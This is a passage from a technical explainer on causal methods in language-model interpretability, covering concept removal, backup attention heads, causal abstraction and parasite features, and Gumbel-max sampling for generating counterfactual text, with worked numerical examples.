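The classifier now gives every input the same score, because $w \cdot h' = 0$. Another classifier may still find the concept along a different direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until linear classifiers do little better than guessing. In amnesic probing, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) feed the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how its predictions change. In CausaLM, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) instead train a second copy of the model until its activations no longer reveal the concept, then compare the two copies' predictions. The extra training includes a task meant to preserve related concepts.

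If removing grammatical number increases agreement errors, the network was probably using it. If errors don't increase, the result is harder to interpret, because a linear projection can leave behind information stored in a nonlinear form. Mueller and colleagues report that nonlinear removal methods tend to work better. A projection can also remove other information that lies along the same directions. And as with the center of the circle, the resulting vector may be one that no text would produce.

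### Two rocks and one bottle

A component can play a role in producing an output even when a well-chosen change to its activations leaves that output almost untouched. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* is mainly about why this can happen. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the shattering is overdetermined. If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither rock is a cause.

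The same thing could happen with neurons. Imagine two neurons that each contribute 6 to the activation of a third, which levels off at 7:

| Neurons left active | Activation of the third neuron |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only one (either) | 6 |
| Neither | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone lowers the third by just 1. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 2 will discard both, although either one alone produces nearly the whole activation. The two neurons needn't have the same function. Mueller imagines one that responds to geographical terms, another that responds to political terms, and a third that promotes country names. The first two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would distinguish them.

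It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller cites evidence that networks contain a lot of redundancy, such as the fact that people can remove many of a model's weights with little loss in performance. But he admits that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. The saturating neurons are possible, as Mueller says other researchers had shown, but in 2024 they were not known to occur in large models.

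### Backup heads

The evidence for preemption is much better. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would have broken the bottle.

The standard example in language models is GPT-2 small completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads called name movers help promote "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and these backup heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head separately.

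Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to find such backups. A backup that does nothing until the main heads are gone can have the same activations and the same ablation effect as a head that never matters. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, and score it by the growth:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

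Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when head $u$ is removed, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after the main heads $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The score ranks a randomly chosen one of the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best standard method they tried on the intact network did so about 67% of the time. When they instead removed three different heads, removing them did similar damage, but the score was no better than chance at finding the backups. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular main heads, not to damage in general.

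Nanda notes that backup heads usually contribute a little to the task and contribute much more once a main head is removed. He guesses that GPT-2 developed them because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero. But he adds that they reportedly also appear to some extent in GPT-Neo, which wasn't trained with dropout.

Ahmad and colleagues reject the picture of a backup that switches on. In their account, some components push against the network's answer all the time, in proportion to the signal behind it. Removing the signal removes the push, and this looks like repair. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, because each predicts that the answer will survive. So they varied the dose. In four models from different families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the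 right answer on true-or-false questions. They turned this signal down in steps and measured the contribution of other directions further along. A component that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level. Instead, contributions mostly followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes at the midpoint and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the dose. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Seven of the ten heads that they could test in the Mary-and-John circuit also followed the line, and all seven opposed it.

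The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 directions because they visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not carry over to other components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one process is involved. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text from a 410-million-parameter model, one at a time, backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying gradually suppressed it less.

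The two camps could agree on every counterfactual about GPT-2 small. Both can run the network without the three name movers and get the same logits. They disagree about what the backups were doing before the name movers were removed.

### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the hiker's survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

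Networks can easily contain the same pattern. Suppose neuron A raises neuron B, which adds 2 to the logit of "are", but A also subtracts 2 from that logit through a path that bypasses B. Ablating A changes B, and ablating B changes the output, but ablating A does not change the output.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has given conditions that are sufficient for C to depend on A, which Mueller restates. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two values of A, and likewise for B and C. The dependence carries through if

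1. $A = a_1$ leads to $B = b_1$;
2. $B = b_1$ leads to $C = c_1$;
3. $A = a_2$ leads to $B = b_2$;
4. $A = a_2$ and $B = b_2$ together lead to $C = c_2$;
5. $c_1 \neq c_2$.

The hiker example fails the last condition. The hiker survives when the boulder falls and they duck, and also when no boulder falls and they don't duck, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same. Another sufficient set has only two conditions: A can bring about every value of B, and every causal path from A to C runs through B. The example fails the second of these because the boulder can kill the hiker by a path that doesn't involve ducking.

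Mueller thinks neurons will rarely meet either set. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone seldom determines B's value. The number of paths from A to C also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The exception is a bottleneck, a point that all the information has to pass through. The full vector of activations at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it contains too much information to interpret easily. Mueller suggests that concept removal may also avoid this problem if it changes the whole vector, since that vector is a bottleneck, but he leaves the question open.

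A circuit limited to components that affect the output therefore leaves out the steps that produce what those components use, but a circuit that includes every local influence becomes too big to understand.

Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small open model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier researchers had traced its prediction of "4" after items 1, 2 and 3 through a circuit of features, which are directions found by a separate network trained to break activations into more interpretable pieces. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into it, so the source of the next-item signal was unclear.

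Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the next detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the one after that detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with a feature for all commas and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. The feature in layer 3 therefore seems to be mainly about numbers rather than sequences in general. The new circuit also included features for numbered citations, which may just reflect the texts he used. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and because he had nearly 600,000 features to search, he estimated their effects from gradients rather than ablating each one. Still, the case shows that requiring an effect on the final output can hide part of the explanation.

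### Why Mueller keeps counterfactuals

He recommends that researchers read each link in a circuit as a local claim unless they have a reason to think the chain is transitive, and that they keep at least some components that affect only other components. He also recommends using varied data, which makes it easier to discard features that matter for only a few inputs. To find backups, researchers can remove the components they already know about and test the rest again.

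Overdetermination is harder because there may be no known component to start from. Testing every combination is impossible, but a search that adds one component at a time may be feasible. Mueller also recommends ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it isn't. Injection would detect the saturating neurons, because switching on either one when both are inactive raises the third from 0 to 6. He suggests building small networks with known redundancies to check whether a method finds them.

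In reply to the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable, Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically hide those kinds. He also considers the objection that effects in networks come in degrees, whereas rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing. Mueller grants that degrees help with partial causes. But a strong effect of A on B and a strong effect of B on the output don't imply a strong effect of A on the output, and researchers usually apply a cutoff, like the cutoff of 2 above, that turns degrees back into yes or no.

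Mueller also looks at other theories of causation and doesn't find a better one for this purpose. Theories based on regular patterns tend to confuse causes with correlations. Physical theories say that a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, and it is unclear what that quantity would be in a modern language model. Many rival theories exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe in fields such as medicine, but they are easy to obtain in a network, where researchers can see and change everything. Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient for interpreting networks if people read the results correctly. He thinks the difficulty is handling redundancy and broken chains at scale, and he doesn't argue that counterfactuals in a network are undefined.

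### When a swap seems to reveal an algorithm

The results of changing activations are hardest to interpret correctly when the claim is about a whole algorithm. Causal abstraction, a framework developed largely by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, makes such claims precise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a hand-built example of a small network that implements a certain algorithm, though one can't tell this from its weights. The network matches the algorithm because both have the same counterfactual behavior.

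Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. In an algorithm with a separate variable for the carry, copying the carry from the second problem into the first would change the answer from 91 to 81. If a network works the same way, copying some part of its activations should produce the same wrong answer. Researchers call this copying an interchange intervention. They repeat it over many pairs of inputs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's.

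Since the carry may not line up with any neuron, they first re-express the activations with a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map. Writing $\phi_1$ for the part that is supposed to hold the carry and $\phi_2$ for the rest, the new activation vector is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_1(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_2(h_{\text{base}})\big),$$

where "base" is the problem being solved and "source" is the one that supplies the carry. A method called distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. This is where the trouble starts, because a flexible enough $\phi$ can do the work itself.

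*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, an unrestricted $\phi$ can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation vector that leads to it. Roughly, $\phi$ can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to values that produce that answer.

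They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the Mary-and-John task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that older philosophical arguments held that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation, and that many people assumed requiring the right counterfactual behavior would block these arguments. The paper describes this theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind.

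One natural reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their maps failed, which suggests that the maps had memorized the names. But the maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set isn't enough.

The other reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 2025 experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the network learned the task, which is what one would hope. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. They tried to find a rule that no competent English model should follow: singular verbs after "the man" and plural verbs after "the woman".

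A toy version shows how the trick works. Suppose that a network stores gender as $g$, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and grammatical number as $n$, and that it writes "are" whenever $n$ is above zero. Both nouns are singular, so $n = -0.5$ for each, and $g$ has no effect on the verb. Now re-express the activations as a sum $s = g + n$ and a difference $d = g - n$, which is just a rotation with some rescaling:

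| | $g$ | $n$ | $s$ | $d$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "The man" with $s$ from "The woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Copying $s$ makes the verb plural because the swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number. It also leaves the network with a gender value of 0, which neither noun produces. The counterfactual is true, since the network would write "are" with these activations, but it would be a mistake to infer that gender influences the verb when nobody intervenes.

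Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and found one for the gender rule in a real model with a billion parameters. They used a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment of two coordinates, which worked much better than a rotation alone. They also found one for the carry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This case is more worrying because a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the carry as a plausible part of how models add.

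Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2024, in which a patch combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. They called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no downstream effect doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. *Parasite Features* objects instead to the link between directions. Each direction may be active and useful on its own, but a map that connects them is misleading if the network normally doesn't.

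To tell the cases apart, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that each map had found and recorded the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the activations for the inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

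They also removed the two dimensions supposedly responsible for the carry. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so those dimensions apparently weren't necessary. But this test is itself an ablation, and they acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss.

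## How can a sampled string be given a definite counterfactual?

Editing a network has a definite effect on its logits, but the sampled text also depends on the rule that turns random noise into tokens, and the softmax does not determine that rule.

In the invented example, "Paris", "France" and "Europe" have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A simple way to sample, called inverse transform sampling, is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three stretches of those lengths, draw a number $r$ uniformly from the interval, and pick the token whose stretch contains it. *Heads or Tails* (2025), which also treats a language model as a causal model, gives the sampler one such number per token. If $r$ is 0.7, the token is "France" when the stretches come in the order above, but "Europe" when "Europe" comes second. Both orders give every token the right probability, so nobody could tell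 from the outputs which was used. But the token that $r = 0.7$ would have picked under other probabilities depends on the order.

Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. therefore include the sampling rule in the causal model. Both groups chose a rule that Oberst and Sontag (2019) had used in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to ask whether hospital patients would have survived under a different treatment policy.

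### Gumbel-max sampling

Under this rule, every token gets a random number of its own. The sampler draws independent noise $U(w)$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

$$w_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_{w}\,\big(\ell(w) + U(w)\big).$$

The noise comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(U \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Nearly nine in ten values fall between −1 and 3. A computer can sample a value by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$.

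In the example, the logits of "Paris", "France" and "Europe" are 2, 1 and 0. If the noise added to them is 0.2, 1.6 and −0.5, the totals are 2.2, 2.6 and −0.5, so the sampler picks "France" even though "Paris" has the highest logit. Over many draws of the noise, the sampler picks "Paris" about 67% of the time, which is its softmax probability.

Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, use the example of people arriving at a poster presentation to explain why. Students arrive at random at an average rate of 8 an hour, and professors at 2 an hour. The first person to arrive is a student with probability $8/(8+2) = 0.8$.

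Gumbel-max sampling is the same kind of race. If $U$ is Gumbel noise, $e^{-U}$ has the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing that time by $e^{\ell(w)}$ gives the waiting time for an event with rate $e^{\ell(w)}$, so the token with the highest total $\ell(w) + U$ has the shortest wait. "Paris" has a rate of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, "France" 2.7 and "Europe" 1, so "Paris" comes first with probability $7.4/11.1 \approx 0.67$.

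The formal proof is a short integral. For $w$ to win with a total of $x$, every other total must be below $x$. The total of token $v$ is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\ell(v)-x})$. Multiplying these probabilities by the density of $w$'s own total and integrating over $x$ gives

$$P(w \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell(w)-x}\, \exp(-Z e^{-x})\, dx = e^{\ell(w)} \int_0^\infty e^{-Zs}\, ds = \frac{e^{\ell(w)}}{Z},$$

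where $Z = \sum_v e^{\ell(v)}$ and the second step substitutes $s = e^{-x}$. The result is the softmax.

In the poster example, knowing when the first person arrived doesn't help anyone guess whether it was a student or a professor. Similarly, the size of the winning total is independent of which token won, which makes it possible to work backward from a text to its noise.

### Generation as a structural equation model

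With this rule in place, Ravfogel and colleagues can write the whole process as two equations for each position $t$ in the text:

$$H_t = E\,h_\theta(W_{<t}) + b, \qquad W_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_{w}\,\big(H_t(w) + U_t(w)\big).$$

The network $h_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, turns the text so far into a vector, which the matrix $E$ and the vector $b$ turn into the logits $H_t$. All the randomness is in the noise $U_t(w)$. The weights count as variables in the causal model. Editing them with MEMIT to make the language model place the Louvre in Rome is therefore an intervention in Pearl's sense, and so is forcing a particular token to appear.

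The usual definition of a structural equation model allows only a finite number of variables, which is too few here because a string can have any length. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore treat every text as an infinite sequence, in which the end token repeats forever once it has appeared.

But an infinite set of equations can fail to determine the values of its variables, even if no variable depends on itself. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give an example in which each variable is 0 or 1 and copies the next one, so $X_1 = X_2$, $X_2 = X_3$, and so on. The variables could all be 0 or all be 1, because the chain of dependence never reaches a starting point. The equations therefore don't determine what happens, let alone what would have happened.

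Ravfogel and colleagues rule this out by requiring the order of dependence to be well-founded, which means that it contains no infinite descending chain

$$V_{n_1} \succ V_{n_2} \succ V_{n_3} \succ \cdots,$$

where $V_{n_1} \succ V_{n_2}$ means that $V_{n_2}$ comes earlier in the order. A language model easily meets this requirement. The thousandth token depends on the 999 before it, but any chain of dependence stops at or before the first token. One can therefore work out the values from left to right, and each combination of noise and intervention gives exactly one sequence.

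That sequence could still go on forever without an end token, in which case it isn't a string. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model tight if it has zero probability of generating such a sequence, and they prove that many popular families of language models are tight.

### Inferring noise that nobody recorded

If the noise that produced a text is lost, one has to draw noise from the values that could have produced it. Oberst and Sontag mention a crude way to do this by repeatedly drawing fresh noise and discarding every draw that gives the wrong token. If the observed token had a probability of 0.001, this would take a thousand attempts on average.

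A faster method reverses the usual order. *A\* Sampling* (2014) describes how to draw the highest total first and then draw the others conditional on it. Ravfogel and colleagues build their algorithm, hindsight Gumbel sampling, on this idea. At each position in the original text, it does the following:

1. Compute the original model's logits $\ell(v)$ from the text up to that position.
2. Draw the total of the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$.
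3. Draw the total of every other token $v$ from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\ell(v)$ and truncated so that the result can't exceed the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

The algorithm then generates the counterfactual from left to right. At each position, it computes the changed model's logits from the counterfactual text so far, adds the noise inferred for that position, and picks the token with the highest total. If the counterfactual is longer than the original, the algorithm draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

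Step 2 does not depend on which token was observed, because the winning total has the same distribution whichever token wins. A less probable winner therefore has larger noise on average. If the observed token had a probability of 0.01, its noise averages about 5.2, compared with about 0.6 for Gumbel noise in general. The counterfactual reuses this noise, so the token keeps that advantage.

Once the text is known, the noise at each position affects only the token at that position, so the positions can be handled separately and one pass of the original model over the text gives all the logits.

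If the original text stopped because the sampler drew the end token, that draw is also evidence about the noise, and the same four steps should apply to it. The published algorithm instead switches to fresh noise right after the last ordinary token. This is correct only if the text stopped at a length limit, such as the 25-token limit in Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiment.

### One step by hand

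Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original text has *a* at this position. We can use the logarithms of the probabilities as the logits, since the two differ by the same constant for every token. Then $Z$ is 1 and $\log Z$ is 0, so the winning total comes from the standard Gumbel distribution.

Say that step 2 gives a total of 0.9 for a, and that step 3 gives −0.4 for b and 0.3 for c, both below 0.9 as required. Subtracting the log-probabilities gives the noise. An edit to the model then changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and adding the same noise to the new log-probabilities gives the new totals:

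| Token | Old probability | Old total | Noise | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.593 | 0.2 | −0.016 |
| b | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.804 | 0.3 | −0.400 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.909 | 0.5 | 1.216 |

Token c has the highest new total, so it is the counterfactual token. It had the same noise originally, also the most of any token, but its probability was too low to give it the highest total.

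### One original, many counterfactuals

The outcome depends on the totals the algorithm happened to draw. If the winning total had been 3 instead of 0.9 and the others had stayed the same, a's noise would have been 3.693 and its new total 2.084. Token a would still have beaten c, so the token would not have changed.

Nothing in the original text shows which of these draws is right, so the answer is a probability distribution. In this example, one can calculate it exactly:

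| Token | Counterfactual, given that the original was a | Fresh draw from the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 20% |
| b | 14% | 30% |
| c | 46% | 50% |

Seeing `a` in the original doubles the chance of `a` in the edited model, from 20% to 40%. Half of all originals have `a` at this position and 40% of those keep it, which accounts for the entire 20% in the last column. The two columns are therefore consistent, and an original `b` or `c` never turns into `a`.

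The number of possible counterfactuals multiplies over a whole text, so one can draw several and see how much they vary. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactuals for each of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients and classified the patients by the most common outcome.

Noise also belongs to a position in the text rather than to a word or an idea, which causes another problem. One edit that Ravfogel and colleagues tested moves koalas from Australia to New Zealand. "Australia" is one token in GPT2-XL and "New Zealand" is two, so the edited text can fall one position behind. The noise that helped produce the word after "Australia" is then used to choose "Zealand", where it makes almost no difference, and each later word gets the noise inferred for the word after it. The two texts can therefore diverge even where the edit is irrelevant to what follows.

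### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Temperature changes, top-k sampling and top-p (nucleus) sampling adjust the probabilities before the draw. These adjustments involve no chance, so Ravfogel and colleagues count them as part of the network's computation. For top-k, they suggest setting the logits of the excluded tokens to a large negative number and then sampling as usual.

Chatzi and colleagues do the equivalent by choosing the token with the highest total from only the remaining tokens. This gives the right probabilities because Gumbel-max sampling works on any subset of the vocabulary, as Huijben and colleagues explain. With "Europe" excluded, for instance, "Paris" is chosen with probability $7.4/(7.4+2.7) \approx 0.73$. However, Chatzi and colleagues warn that the cutoff can break counterfactual stability, which limits the tokens the outcome may switch to.

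A token excluded by top-$k$ sampling was not in the original draw, so the text contains no information about its noise. If an edit moves that token into the top $k$, its noise is effectively fresh. Inferring noise from an existing text also requires knowing the sampling settings that produced it, because the same text implies different noise under different settings.

### How the two proposals differ

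| | Ravfogel and colleagues | Chatzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | No limit | At most $K$ tokens |
| What changes | The model or the text | The prompt or a token in the output |
| Noise | Inferred from the text | Recorded during generation |
| Answer | A distribution over strings | One string |

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the length limit as a simplification that lets the other group use an ordinary causal model with finitely many variables. The limit makes very little difference in practice, since anyone who runs a model limits the length of its output. The definition needs infinitely many variables only to cover a language model as a distribution over all strings.

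The difference in what changes also seems to be mostly one of emphasis. The causal model of Chatzi and colleagues contains a function that maps the text so far to the next token's probabilities. An intervention can replace that function, so their model also allows swapping in an edited network and replaying the recorded noise. They study different questions, such as how a story about Captain Lyra would have continued if her name had been Maeve.

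Chatzi and colleagues build Gumbel-max sampling into the program that generates the text, so the noise they replay for a counterfactual is the same noise that selected the original tokens. Saving that noise directly would take one number per vocabulary entry for every token generated, or 128 million numbers for a 1,000-token reply with a vocabulary of 128,000. They instead save the random number generator's state, which takes about 16 integers per token in the PyTorch library.

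Ravfogel and colleagues can start from a text without a record of its sampling noise, so their method covers far more cases. But the noise they infer may never have existed, because they generated their original sentences by ordinary sampling, which doesn't require Gumbel noise. The inferred noise is what the sampler could have drawn if it had followed their rule. Beckers objects to the assumption that one can replace the sampling procedure without changing the model.

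Later work has borrowed from both. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, an agent configures a mobile network at an operator's request and then reports on the results. Given a changed request, the method replays the agent's recorded Gumbel noise to generate a new configuration, simulates the network, and then replays the recorded noise for the report to generate a new one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same noise for different language models to reduce the role of chance in comparing them.

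*Gumbel Machine* infers the noise with a shortcut that avoids calculating $Z$. It draws the observed token's noise from a Gumbel distribution truncated from below, so that the token's total always exceeds the highest logit, and then draws the other tokens' noise so that their totals are lower. This noise is always compatible with the text, but its distribution is slightly wrong. In the example with a, b and c, the winning total is never below −0.69, although it should be about 14% of the time. The method also multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor before replaying it, so the rerun might not reproduce the original text even with the original prompt.

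Students wrote the original texts in that paper. They plan ahead and go back to revise, but the causal model assumes that they choose one token at a time from left to right. The paper therefore describes its rewrites as counterfactuals under a stand-in model, not as what the students would have written.

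## Do the model's probabilities settle the answer?

The model's probabilities don't settle the answer. A counterfactual is a claim about which tokens from the edited model go with which tokens from the original. Even if you know every probability the model assigns before and after an edit, you only know how often each version produces each token, not how those tokens are paired.

### Models that no experiment can tell apart

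The problem also arises for causal models other than language models. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, calls two causal models interventionally equivalent if they predict the same probabilities of outcomes for every intervention. They are counterfactually equivalent if they also predict the same joint probabilities for the outcomes of different interventions in a single case. Two models can be interventionally equivalent without being counterfactually equivalent.

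De Lara's example is an imaginary trial in which patients receive a random dose $T$ between 0 and 10. Health at dose $t$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around the average $m(t) = 10\sin(\pi t/14)$. The average is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Two of the models that fit this are

$$Y = m(T) + U \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = m(T) + \mathrm{sign}(5 - T)\,U,$$

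where $U$ is standard normal noise. The second model flips the sign of the noise for doses above 5. Since a standard normal distribution is symmetric around zero, the flip changes nothing that the trial could measure.

Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, 2.8 below average for that dose. If she had received 6, the first model would predict a score of 6.9, again 2.8 below average, while the second would predict 12.6, 2.8 above average. Data from more patients would not help us choose between the models, because nobody can observe Alice's response to both doses in the same circumstances.

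De Lara reports that the statistician Philip Dawid called such claims "metaphysical" in 2000 and advised researchers to limit themselves to interventions. De Lara replies that people need claims about individuals anyway, since ideas such as harm and fairness depend on them. For example, a drug that helps patients on average can still have harmed Alice.

In a language model, the sampling rule plays the part of the unknown equation.

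### The same probabilities, opposite answers

Beckers shows how wide the disagreement can be, using a tiny language model whose prompt and answer are each 0 or 1. The model answers 1 with probability $p$ when the prompt is 1, and with probability $q$ when the prompt is 0.

If noise determines the answer to each prompt, there are only four kinds of noise. One makes the answer match the prompt, one reverses it, and the other two give the same answer whatever the prompt. The table shows two ways of dividing the probability among them when $p$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.5 (the numbers are invented).

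| Kind of noise | Answer to prompt 1 | Answer to prompt 0 | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reverse | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

In both models, the answer to prompt 1 is 1 with probability 0.3, and the answer to prompt 0 is 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose the prompt was 1 and the answer was 1. In model 1, the noise must have been the "copy" kind, so the answer to prompt 0 would have been 0. In model 2, it must have been the "always 1" kind, so the answer to prompt 0 would have been 1.

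The probability that the answer would have been 0 is therefore 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Blends of the two models give every value in between. This construction works whenever $p \le q$ and $p + q \le 1$.

### Four answers for one token

The same thing happens with the sampling rules that people really use. In the three-token example from the discussion of Gumbel-max sampling, the original model gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edited model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The original text has *a*. The probability that each token would have appeared instead depends on the rule:

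| Sampling rule | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order *a*, *b*, *c* | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Inverse transform, order *b*, *a*, *c* | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 13.8% | 46.2% |
| Fresh draw | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If inverse transform sampling uses the order *a*, *b*, *c*, an original output of *a* means that the random number $r$ was below 0.5. After the edit, values of $r$ from 0 to 0.2 give *a*, and values from 0.2 to 0.5 give *b*. So 40% (0.2/0.5) of the possible values of $r$ still give *a*, and 60% give *b*.

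In the order *b*, *a*, *c*, the original *a* means that $r$ was between 0.3 and 0.8. After the edit, *a* covers 0.3 to 0.5 and *c* covers everything from 0.5 up. Again, 40% of the possible values of $r$ give *a*, but now the rest give *c*.

The Gumbel-max row takes a short integral, based on the race between waiting times. Write $x$, $y$ and $z$ for $e^{-U}$ of *a*, *b* and *c*, which are independent exponential variables with an average of 1. Dividing each by its token's probability gives the wait. Since *a* came first originally,

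$$\frac{x}{0.5} < \frac{y}{0.3} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{x}{0.5} < \frac{z}{0.2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y > 0.6x \quad \text{and} \quad z > 0.4x.$$

For *a* to come first again under the new probabilities, $y$ must exceed $1.5x$ and $z$ must exceed $2.5x$. The chance that *a* comes first both times is therefore

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\, e^{-1.5x}\, e^{-2.5x}\, dx = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Dividing by 0.5, the probability of an original *a*, gives 40%.

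For *b* to take over, $y$ must be below $1.5x$ and $z$ must be above $\tfrac{5}{3}y$. The second condition already guarantees that $z$ is above $0.4x$, so the chance of an original *a* and a counterfactual *b* is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-x} \int_{0.6x}^{1.5x} e^{-y}\, e^{-5y/3}\, dy\, dx = \frac{3}{8}\left(\frac{1}{2.6} - \frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 0.0692.$$

Dividing by 0.5 again gives 13.8%, which leaves 46.2% for *c*.

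A fresh draw ignores the original token, so the last row is just the new probabilities.

Three tokens can be listed in six orders. In the two orders that put *b* between *a* and *c*, 60% of the original *a*s become *b*, and in the other four, 60% of them become *c*. A token's place in the list is an arbitrary index number, so it is hard to see why it should affect what the text would have been.

### Counterfactual stability

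Oberst and Sontag looked for a condition that would rule out the strangest results. Their example has four outcomes, with probabilities that change as follows:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 happened, and we want to know what would have happened under the new probabilities. If we used inverse transform sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then $r$ must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, that range belongs to outcome 3, so the counterfactual outcome is 3. This is odd, because outcome 3 has become less likely while outcome 2 is as likely as before. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the counterfactual outcome is 4, which is easier to accept because 4 has become much more likely.

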